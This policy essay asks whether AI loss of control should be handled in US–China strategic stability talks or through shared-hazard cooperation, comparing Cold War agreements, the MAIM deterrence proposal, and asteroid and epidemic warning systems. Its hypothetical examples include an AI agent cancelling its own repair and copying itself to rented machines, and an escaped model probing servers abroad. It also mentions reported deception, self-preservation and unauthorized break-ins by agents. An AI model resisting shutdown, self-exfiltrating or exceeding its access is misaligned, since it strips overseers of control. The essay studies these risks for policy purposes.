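# Loss of control of AI: a danger shared by all states, or a matter for strategic stability talks?

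## The risk, the two kinds of international talks, and why the choice matters

AI researchers and governments use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. The main suspected cause is misalignment, in which the system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. The worry concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and especially agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own with access to computers and the internet. Governments have begun to discuss this risk with one another, and they can draw on two different traditions. In one, rival powers hold talks to keep the threats they pose to each other from ending in war. In the other, states cooperate against dangers that none of them intends, such as epidemics, asteroids and reactor accidents.

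Washington and Beijing are now choosing between these traditions. In September 2026 they agreed to an official AI dialogue, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew on both traditions when he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

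### Misalignment and loss of control

Suppose a cloud-computing company trains an AI agent to keep its customers' services running, rewarding it for every hour without an outage. During training, this reward matches what the company wants. Then its engineers decide to take the agent itself offline for a repair. Because the agent has learned to prevent interruptions, and the repair is one, it cancels the work order. Nobody hacked it or told it to resist repair. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study for the American think tank IST (the Institute for Security and Technology), call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues an unintended objective that worked in training but fails or does harm in a new situation.

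At this point the company has a misaligned agent but still has control, because someone can cut the power. But if the agent has already copied itself to rented machines elsewhere to guard against outages, and the engineers cannot find every copy, the company has lost control, because switching off the original leaves other copies running.

Official definitions share this core but differ in how strict they are. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment as one source among several. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses a stricter definition. In the wording that Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control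 Incident Management*, the systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The cloud company's case meets the European definition as soon as the off switch stops working, but meets the stricter one only if tracking down the copies proves extremely costly or impossible.

Some writers see deeper problems with the concept. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control events from public information, called loss of control "poorly defined to date", and the study concedes that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically counts. Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complains that even people who discuss the subject at length do not first define control. Chin ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose degrees of it to AI far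 below superintelligence, and that this has long been possible. That may well be right as philosophy, but it is too broad for diplomacy, because no foreign ministry will call a meeting about a chatbot that slipped past a guardrail.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve scenarios from the literature into three bands, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very expensive. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, up to human extinction. The paper acknowledges that the boundaries are rough, and it uses economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and difficulty of interruption. Still, the bands help show what talks between states could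 do. A deviation is normally a matter for the company and its national regulator. In a bounded case, a warning or some help from another state could change the outcome. Talks can help with strict loss of control only before it happens.

Loss of control could also result from "pure malfunctions", which Stix and colleagues distinguish from misalignment. They expect that these would still happen occasionally even if someone solved alignment. The difference between the two hardly matters to a neighbouring state, since nobody intended either.

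Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call loss of control a hypothetical state, but they add that each of their seven warning signs, which include deception, self-preservation and the unauthorized acquisition of resources, has already appeared across experiments, academic research and deployed products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that the findings so far concern component capabilities and do not establish that current systems can cause full loss of control. That caution still seems right, even after a year in which hundreds of agents broke into an outside company's platform during a safety exercise, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

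### Misuse and military accidents

Misuse is a different problem, in which a person directs the system to do harm and the system obeys. For example, a criminal might have a model write malicious software, or an intelligence service might have it attack a power grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies loss of control as a malfunction and treats malicious use separately. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution drew a similar distinction for VOA between accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The two categories can overlap, however. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* points out that loss of control could also result from people deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. They might want it to do harm, but they would have no control over what it did next.

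Military accidents with narrow AI are different again. Narrow AI does one job, such as picking out hostile aircraft in radar returns. If it mistakes an airliner for a bomber and an officer fires on its advice, the result could be a war. The fault lies in misplaced trust, because the officer could have ignored the software or switched it off at any moment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios for how AI errors would start or escalate a conflict.

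### Threat or hazard

Three questions help to decide what kind of danger a government faces: whether anyone intends the harm, whether anyone can aim it, and whether anyone gains from it. For a nuclear missile, all three answers are yes. It is an adversarial threat, meaning harm that one state could choose to do to another. An asteroid, for which all three answers are no, is a shared hazard, meaning a danger that no state intends and that could harm many states wherever it arises.

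| Case | Does anyone intend the harm? | Can anyone aim it? | Does anyone gain from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | Yes | Yes | The attacker expects to |
| AI cyberattack on a state's orders (misuse) | Yes | Yes | The attacker expects to |
| Officer fires on a narrow AI's bad advice | No | Yes, at the wrong target | Probably not |
| Reactor accident | No | No | No |
| Asteroid impact | No | No | No |
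| Loss of control of frontier AI | No state, in the typical case | Doubtful | Not from the harm itself |

In the last row, "anyone" means states and people. Gruetzemacher uses "adversarial loss of control" for a system that works to undermine human control, and "accidental" for cases with structural causes, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise them. Under the three questions, both are shared hazards as long as no state wanted them, because the test concerns relations between governments, and a government facing a rogue system is not necessarily facing a hostile government.

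It is doubtful that a state could aim this harm at a rival, because it would have little assurance that an uncontrolled system released in the rival's networks would stay there. The question about gain concerns the harm itself, which is easy to confuse with the activity that creates the risk. A nuclear reactor's owner gets electricity, while the neighbours share the risk without the benefit. Frontier AI distributes benefit and risk in a similar way, but the potential benefit is much larger, so a state can have strong reasons to risk an accident it does not want.

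### Two kinds of talks

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Strategic stability talks are official talks, usually between such rivals, that try to preserve it. Each side assumes that the other could hurt it on purpose. Each wants to know enough about the other's forces and intentions to avoid mistaking an exercise or a malfunction for the start of an attack, and each expects the other to match any concession it makes. The phrase is also used more loosely. After the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, the White House promoted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they did not mean the same thing by it. Chinese officials and scholars apply the phrase to the relationship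 as a whole. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), one scholar ties it to Taiwan and another to trade. AI can therefore come up in discussions of "strategic stability" without anyone having treated it as an arms control matter.

Common-threat venues are the bodies and agreements through which states manage a shared hazard. States in these venues assume that the hazard can arise anywhere without anyone intending it, so they put most of their effort into watching for it, warning others and limiting the damage. Membership tends to be wide because the trouble may begin in a state that stays out. For AI, the closest parallel is probably the transboundary accident, an unintended event that starts in one state's activity and harms others, as at Chernobyl in 1986. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue along these lines that in aviation,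 nuclear power and medical devices, systems that had passed extensive testing still behaved in ways their operators could not stop in time. The parallel is limited because an AI system, unlike a melting reactor, could copy itself into a neighbouring country or work against the people trying to shut it down.

Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American policy specialists, have already put the shared-hazard view to Chinese counterparts. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they describe a visit to Shanghai and Beijing that April, where they argued that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone and that working together on them is not a concession. They also brought a warning method from the intelligence services. The two traditions mix easily in practice, which is one reason to distinguish them clearly when writing about them.

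### A model escapes

Suppose a developer in state A finds that one of its most capable models has copied itself out of the company's network. The copy is running in a commercial data centre in state B, A's main rival, and has begun to probe other machines nearby, so the developer calls its government.

If A's officials treat this as a matter between adversaries, they will think first about how it looks to B. Software that plainly comes from A, and that only a few developers in the world could have built, is breaking into computers in B. B's security services cannot tell from the outside whether anyone sent it. A's officials will therefore ask whether B will see an attack and how it would respond. They may send a reassurance from leader to leader that reveals as little as possible about the model, or they may say nothing and hope. They will certainly worry about the file on those servers,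 because it contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and B could keep them.

Officials who see the loss of control as a shared hazard think they must warn state B first, then the company that runs the data centre, then any other state where the copy might rent machines next. The warning must also contain different information: how to recognize the model's traffic, what the model can do, and how to stop it without leaving a second copy behind.

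The label could affect whether the response works. Gruetzemacher divides a response into containment, which cuts the system off from computing, networks and power, and neutralization, which removes it for good. If the authorities lift containment too early, they may have to start again, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other devices. Gruetzemacher mostly sets geopolitics aside, but observes that an incident inside one state may require either coordinating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. In the imagined case, either B shuts the system down at A's request, or A intrudes into B's data centre and shuts it down itself. B would have trouble telling that intrusion from the attack that A was anxious to deny.

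In practice, A's officials would have to ask both questions, probably within the same hour. The case also resembles what specialists expect the US–China channel to handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notification would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Such rules matter here because A's government knows about the imagined incident only because the developer called.

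The choice between the two kinds of talks affects incentives, participation and disclosure. If the danger is an adversarial threat, a state that takes burdensome precautions gives its rival an advantage and will want matching restraint in return. If it is a shared hazard, each state has some reason to control its own systems whatever the other does, though it may still hope that others will carry the burden. Participation depends on where the danger can start and where it can spread. Two rivals can settle many of the threats they pose to each other, but a model could escape from a developer in a third country or run in a data centre there that will rent to it. Disclosure may be the hardest to reconcile with rivalry, because a state cannot help its rival find an escaped copy without revealing roughly what the model can do and where its weights are, both of which the rival's intelligence service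 would want to know.

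## What strategic stability talks are built to manage

In June 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union were finishing START, a treaty to cut their long-range nuclear weapons, and agreed on the goals of further talks. According to their joint statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), the talks were meant to reduce the risk of war and ensure strategic stability. The two governments would do this by making their forces more likely to survive an attack, removing incentives for a nuclear first strike, putting fewer warheads on each missile, and finding the right relationship between offensive and defensive weapons.

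The number of warheads on each missile can decide whether a state gains by striking first. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries ten warheads, one state can fire 20 missiles, destroy all 100 of the other's, and have 80 left. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire before the other does. If every missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys only 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the other state still has 50. Neither state then gains by firing first, even if they are just as hostile to each other.

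This way of thinking was already thirty years old. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the American economist Schelling (2005) argued that enemies could work together to make their forces less prone to accident and less dependent on striking quickly. This might even mean buying more weapons of the right kind. Submarines, for example, are hard to find and destroy, so their owner can wait out an ambiguous warning. Schelling did not think this required trust, and he suspected that the two sides would have to acknowledge their distrust before they could reach a real understanding.

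A year later Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the definition of arms control that Michael Krepon calls the most widely used in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). It starts from the observation that potential enemies, despite their conflict, share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway.

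Negotiators in this tradition assume that each government knows whose missiles threaten it and whom it has to talk to. They also assume that the rival chooses whether to attack and can be deterred by the threat of retaliation. They need concessions to trade as well. In 1990 the American and Soviet governments promised to tell each other every January how they planned to change the numbers of their strategic arms that year, and each gave up some secrecy because the other did. Schelling thought the main sanction behind any arms control agreement was the expectation that each side would abstain only if the other did. He thought this expectation helped sustain the pause in nuclear testing of his day, which both sides were observing without a treaty.

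### Why misalignment fits badly

The cloud company's agent described earlier cancelled its own repair and copied itself to rented machines. If those machines are in another country, that country's government can work out which government to call. But the government it calls did not choose the intrusion, and threatening to retaliate against it will not make the agent stop. At most, the threat might make that government supervise its companies better in future.

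Safety fixes are also harder to trade than missiles. A state that scraps missiles wants something in return because it loses some ability to hurt its rival. Fixing models that resist shutdown takes time and money, but the state gives up nothing else it wanted to keep. In a close race, the delay and expense could be large enough to bargain over, but the states would then be bargaining over the race, and the models' misbehaviour would only have prompted it.

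Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, has compared the two problems from a practitioner's side. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, sees some merit in the analogy with nuclear arms control but lists five contrasts. Four of them are practical:

- Verification is harder. Missiles and warheads have signatures that inspectors can detect and count, while algorithms are hard to count and their capabilities are harder still to discern.
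- Civilian and military uses are more entangled. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long experience of policing the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can advance research and help to kill people.
- Private companies lead the work, at least in the United States, and they compete with one another, so governments cannot settle everything between themselves.
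- Experts disagree about how far and how fast AI will develop. Nuclear negotiators basically knew what kind of weapon they were dealing with.

Sullivan also writes that arms control has dealt chiefly with states threatening other states. AI brings that threat too, along with threats from terrorists and other non-state groups and the risk of misalignment.

This last contrast, about who threatens whom, matters most for choosing between the two kinds of talks, because it is the only one that bears on whether arms control is the right kind of treaty. The four practical contrasts would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its government wanted, and they suggest only that an AI arms control treaty would be hard to write and harder to check. Sullivan does not conclude that misalignment should be discussed elsewhere. He wants Washington and Beijing to discuss all of these dangers directly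 and at a senior level, and he says that misalignment and non-state threats offer diplomacy different opportunities as well as different challenges. He does not say what the opportunities are, but one is presumably that a government can take advice about a danger it also fears without feeling that it has lost to the other side.

### Accidents that could look like attacks

Sullivan's "chiefly" leaves room for exceptions, including some of the best-known Cold War agreements, which dealt with events that nobody intended. If arms controllers could handle accidents with missiles and warships, perhaps they can do the same for AI.

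The earliest of these agreements set up the hotline. The official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) traces it to the fear that accident, miscalculation or surprise attack might trigger a nuclear war. It adds that such risks can threaten all countries, which comes close to describing a shared hazard. When the two governments signed the memorandum in Geneva, Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The link was modest, with teleprinters in the two capitals connected by a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote its messages in its own language.

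The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. Department of State, 1971) went further. It requires each side to maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its weapons. If an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war, a side must notify the other immediately and try to make the weapon harmless. It must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, it must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other side misinterpreting its actions.

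The incidents-at-sea agreement followed in 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American and Soviet ships had been bumping one another, and their aircraft had been passing dangerously close. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Under the agreement, each navy takes steps to avoid collisions, stays out of the other's formations, avoids manoeuvres in heavy sea traffic, and keeps its surveillance ships at a safe distance from what they are watching.

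The negotiators of these three agreements worried about accidents only because the other side might mistake one for an attack and respond to it. This limits the agreements' value as precedents for treating loss of control as a stability matter. The 1971 agreement requires notification only if an incident could create a risk of nuclear war. If a Soviet warhead had leaked plutonium into a Siberian river and endangered people downstream, Moscow would have had no duty under the agreement to tell Washington. The hotline was also used to prevent misunderstanding when nothing had gone wrong. According to the history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to keep Moscow from misunderstanding the movements of the American fleet in the Mediterranean.

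Some of the "incidents" at sea were crews deliberately harassing each other, and the danger was that somebody would go too far. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, explains that the negotiators wanted to prevent a misstep by one captain or aircrew that the other side might take for an act of war. The annual reviews also involved the kind of trading that arms control relies on. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans complained about a pattern of Soviet harassment, it stopped. The Soviets complained about how American aircraft joined up with their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

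All three agreements therefore make the usual assumptions that, although the accident is unintended, the war that might follow would be an identifiable rival's choice, and that information can influence that choice. Schelling had made the same point in 1960, when he listed false alarm, panic, misunderstanding and "loss of control" among the causes of unpremeditated war that both sides should want to prevent. He meant leaders losing control of a crisis or of their own forces. Today's AI term shares his wording by coincidence, but the overlap is useful because an uncontrolled AI system could set off the kind of crisis that worried him.

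An AI accident raises this fear mainly when the AI does something that the rival government might have wanted to do. A model that escapes and rents servers to mine cryptocurrency is a nuisance, but nobody will mistake it for the start of a war. If the same model got into the network that carries a country's missile warning data, the officers on duty would see what they expect to see shortly before an attack, and they would have only minutes to decide what it meant. Evidence that the software came from a rival would make things worse, as would a crisis already under way. The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow, to which China is not a party, would arguably cover this case as written, because the duty to report interference with warning systems does not depend on who or what is interfering.

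Even then, a hotline message would help less with an escaped model than with a missile. After an accidental warhead detonation, an explanation gives the other side most of what it urgently needs, because it can stand down once it knows that no attack is coming. An escaped model would keep running after its owner had explained, and none of the three agreements provides for help in removing it. The other government may also doubt the explanation, because a government that had launched a deliberate intrusion would have good reason to blame a runaway model.

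Stability talks therefore have a limited part to play in loss of control. They can reduce the chance that an AI accident turns into a war. Apart from the promises about each side's own weapons in the 1971 agreement, they were never meant to make the accident less likely or to repair the damage. The 1990 statement is slightly broader, because it calls for measures against the risk of nuclear war resulting from "unexpected technological breakthrough". That phrase covers a breakthrough in AI only to the extent that it might lead to nuclear war.

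### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) tries to bring misalignment under deterrence. Its proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), is meant to deter governments from taking the risk, since nobody can deter an AI system that has escaped human control. The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

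Their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Some state makes an aggressive bid to be first to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. If the project succeeds and the state keeps control, it can dominate its rivals. If the state loses control, it endangers everyone, including its rivals.
3. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they have reason to stop the project before it finishes. They do not need to know which outcome they are preventing.
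4. They are able to stop it, because a large AI project is relatively easy to sabotage.
5. The state can foresee all this, so it does not make the bid.

The sabotage would escalate by degrees. A rival might start with espionage and go on to covert interference, such as tampering with a training run. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply. In Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the most severe step is physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, whether or not anyone negotiates about it. Governments can negotiate about how to keep it from escalating out of control. They could make the steps known in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They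 could also build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, which would help rivals tell a destabilizing project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.

This is a clever way around the problem of fit. A householder who stores leaking gas cylinders against a shared wall means no harm, but the neighbours may still feel entitled to break in and remove them. MAIM likewise treats recklessness as a threat. The reckless state is an identifiable rival, threats might change its decision to race, and states can trade inspections and limits on projects. Misalignment then enters stability talks as one of two reasons to fear a rival's project, the other being that the project will work.

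Critics doubt that the deterrent would work as its nuclear model does. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points out that MAD has a clear red line, because a government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack. It is much less clear which training run, or which improvement in a model's ability to do AI research, should count as a bid for dominance. A rival may act too early and attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait until there is nothing left to deter.

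The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, is more sympathetic to enforcing limits. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) compares MAIM with an earlier proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, for a moratorium that signatories would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre. This kind of enforcement assumes that rivals can observe AI progress at some level and interrupt it there, and that interrupting it would forestall smarter-than-human systems. Both assumptions could fail if the decisive step is an idea that needs only modest hardware.

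Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, object to the whole approach as "unilateral and coercive". Some of their colleagues have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the Cold War, but they want to make the American AI industry resilient enough for the United States to ride out an attack on it.

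The disagreement about resilience stems from the question of what made nuclear deterrence stable. Under MAIM, AI projects have to remain easy to damage, or the threat loses its force. Frelinger and Mueller want them to be hard to damage, as the negotiators of 1990 wanted for nuclear forces. A defender of MAIM could answer that cities stayed vulnerable throughout the Cold War. Schelling compared a nuclear standoff to an exchange of hostages, and on this view data centres are the new hostages. But a hostage is supposed to be harmed only after the other side has broken the deal, whereas sabotage under MAIM has to happen before the project succeeds. A government that thinks its rival is close to success therefore has reason to act early, and stability talks exist largely to remove such reasons.

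Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that governments would resort to sabotage anyway. In their view, no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would threaten any project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival. With the right stabilizing measures, they argue, governments can turn this impulse into deterrence. If they are right that states would make such threats anyway, this is a fair answer to the complaint about coercion, because a critic who dislikes threats would have to explain how to prevent them. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about red lines. Inspections would help, but rivals would have to agree on what inspectors should look for, and that agreement would require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to do without.

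MAIM has two further weaknesses in dealing with misalignment. First, it works only before an accident, because wrecking a data centre does not remove copies of the model elsewhere. Second, most governments would probably not report a near miss with a powerful model, because the report would give a rival evidence that the project is dangerous, and so a reason to sabotage it. Under the 1971 agreement, by contrast, a government makes itself safer by reporting an accident, since this lowers the chance of a mistaken response.

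### How well such talks last

If governments put loss of control on the agenda of stability talks, progress on it will depend partly on disputes unrelated to AI. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first arms control consultations in about five years. China suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Some other talks continued, and four months later Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Sullivan, that single sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

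New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, is another warning. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war against Ukraine. The two governments had already used the only extension the treaty allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready. Washington and Beijing have kept the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 separate from the arms control consultations. That may protect it from a dispute about warheads, but probably not from another dispute about Taiwan.

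The more modest agreements have lasted much better. Washington and Moscow modernized the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, and President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

The incidents-at-sea agreement faced a harder test in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly violating the agreement around the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. According to Winkler, a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the place to seek redress.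 The Americans attended but declined the lavish outings that usually came with the meeting, which annoyed their hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews probably survived because they were narrow and useful, and because the officers who attended could fix what the other side complained about. An AI channel could use the same narrow agenda and yearly meeting. But while an American admiral could order his ships to keep their distance, an American official who hears a complaint about a frontier model would usually have to take it up with a private company.

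## How states cooperate on asteroids, epidemics and reactor accidents

States rely mostly on institutions other than stability talks to prevent unintended dangers and limit the damage they do. Astronomers and space agencies share warnings about asteroids, health ministries have to report outbreaks, and since 1986 governments have had to tell their neighbours about reactor accidents. States' responsibilities differ greatly between these arrangements, largely because the dangers differ in how many states must do their share before everyone is safe.

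### Global public goods

A public good is something that its supplier cannot keep others from enjoying, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lighthouse's light is the usual example. A global public good has both properties for all states. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as examples. Governments tend to supply too little of such goods because each can enjoy what the others pay for.

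The temptation to leave the work to others is stronger for some goods than for others. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts goods by whose effort decides the outcome. A "single best effort" good, such as deflecting an asteroid, is one that one state, or a few, can supply for everyone. If a mission costs $5 billion and the impact would cost the United States alone $50 billion, the United States has reason to fly the mission even if nobody else contributes. It may still wait for a while in the hope that somebody will.

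In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends on the state that contributes least. Polio is the standard example, because a virus that survives in one country can return to all the others. A rich state cannot make up for a gap in vaccination elsewhere by vaccinating more at home, so it has to help close the gap.

The result of an aggregate effort depends on the total of all states' contributions, whereas a best effort depends on the largest single contribution and a weakest link on the smallest. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is an aggregate effort, because a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Each state is therefore tempted to leave the cuts to others.

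In mutual restraint, states agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons. Each might gain by breaking the rule while the others keep it, so the agreement has to make breaking it unattractive. Barrett puts common standards, such as time zones, in a separate category. Cooperation on these is easier, because a state that ignores a standard mostly inconveniences itself.

### Asteroids

Two bodies divide the work on asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which the United Nations recommended, is a collaboration of observers and modellers. In the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), space agencies work out what a spacecraft could do about a dangerous object. Neither body can order a state to do anything. According to the *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), IAWN's statement of intent had 61 signatories from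 28 countries, and SMPAG had 19 members.

Both bodies had agreed in advance when they would act. IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. SMPAG becomes active at the same probability, but only for objects larger than 50 metres.

The first real test was asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile that searches for asteroids for NASA reported it on 27 December 2024. Three centres, including one at NASA and one at the European Space Agency, then calculated its orbit independently. Once all three agreed that the chance of an impact had passed 1%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued a warning on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3% and the size at 40 to 90 metres, enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away.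 The area at risk ran from the eastern Pacific through northern South America and Africa to South Asia. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, this was the first time the UN's space office had needed to pass such a warning to every member state.

SMPAG met in Vienna a week later. NASA and its Chinese counterpart attended, as did the space agencies of Pakistan and India, two countries in the region at the eastern end of the corridor. The group concluded that it was too early to act. IAWN (2025) had meanwhile decided to write again if the probability rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for starting to plan on the ground, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April.

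The probability of an impact reached 3.1% on 18 February and fell to 0.004% five days later. Such a rise and fall is normal because early observations leave a wide band of possible positions, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As the band narrows, the Earth covers a larger share, until the band no longer includes the Earth. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reported in March 2026 that later observations had also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

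The warning system did what its members had designed it to do, with American and Chinese officials in the same room. But it was an easy test, because nobody had done anything wrong or could gain by hiding an asteroid that any well-equipped observatory could see. The scare also ended before anyone had to pay for anything. The European Space Agency had expected that, if the probability of impact stayed above 1%, SMPAG would make recommendations to the UN and might start comparing spacecraft missions. States would then have faced harder questions, such as who would be responsible if a push was too weak and moved the point of impact along the corridor from one country to another. SMPAG's legal working group was still preparing its report on such matters, including liability and the obligation to inform and act, and was looking for money to pay its coordinator.

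There is also an old worry that the technology for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), the planetary scientists Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that any method for pushing an asteroid off a collision course could also push a harmless one onto a collision course. They thought the second task was harder, though not by orders of magnitude. They gave the example of the asteroid 1991 OA, which nuclear explosions with a combined yield of about 60 megatons could steer into the Earth in 2070.

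They put the chance of a natural impact large enough to disrupt civilization at one in a few thousand over the next century. They could not calculate the chance that a tyrant, a fanatic or a careless technician would misuse the means of deflection, but thought it was probably much higher. Because a good survey would give decades of warning, governments could look for asteroids first and put off building the means to move them until they found one that needed moving.

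Most of the worry that states would use asteroid deflection as a weapon of war now looks weak. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis from the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, argues that it is much easier to make an asteroid miss the Earth than to make it hit. ("SSSB" stands for small solar system body.) An asteroid weapon would also take months to arrive, giving the victim time to push it away again, and any state able to build one already has faster weapons. This seems right about governments, which want weapons they can time and aim. But a remedy for a shared hazard can still give its owner a new power over everyone else.

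### Epidemics

The main rules on outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state. Governments agreed on the current version in 2005 under the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. A government that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to assess whether it is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. For a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, it must report even a single case.

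A government therefore has to report before it knows how bad the outbreak is. The WHO can also act on reports from elsewhere, such as the press or a doctors' mailing list. It can ask the government to confirm them, and the government must then send a first reply within 24 hours.

Early warning of an epidemic still depends heavily on the state where the outbreak begins. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese authorities for details on 1 January and got them on 3 January, while the virus was already spreading. Governments also have a reason to hesitate before reporting an outbreak, because other states often respond with travel bans.

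After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments negotiated a further treaty, the Pandemic Agreement. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted it on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but no state is bound by it yet because countries cannot sign or ratify it until they have agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens. In May 2026, negotiators asked for up to another year to finish the annex (Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*).

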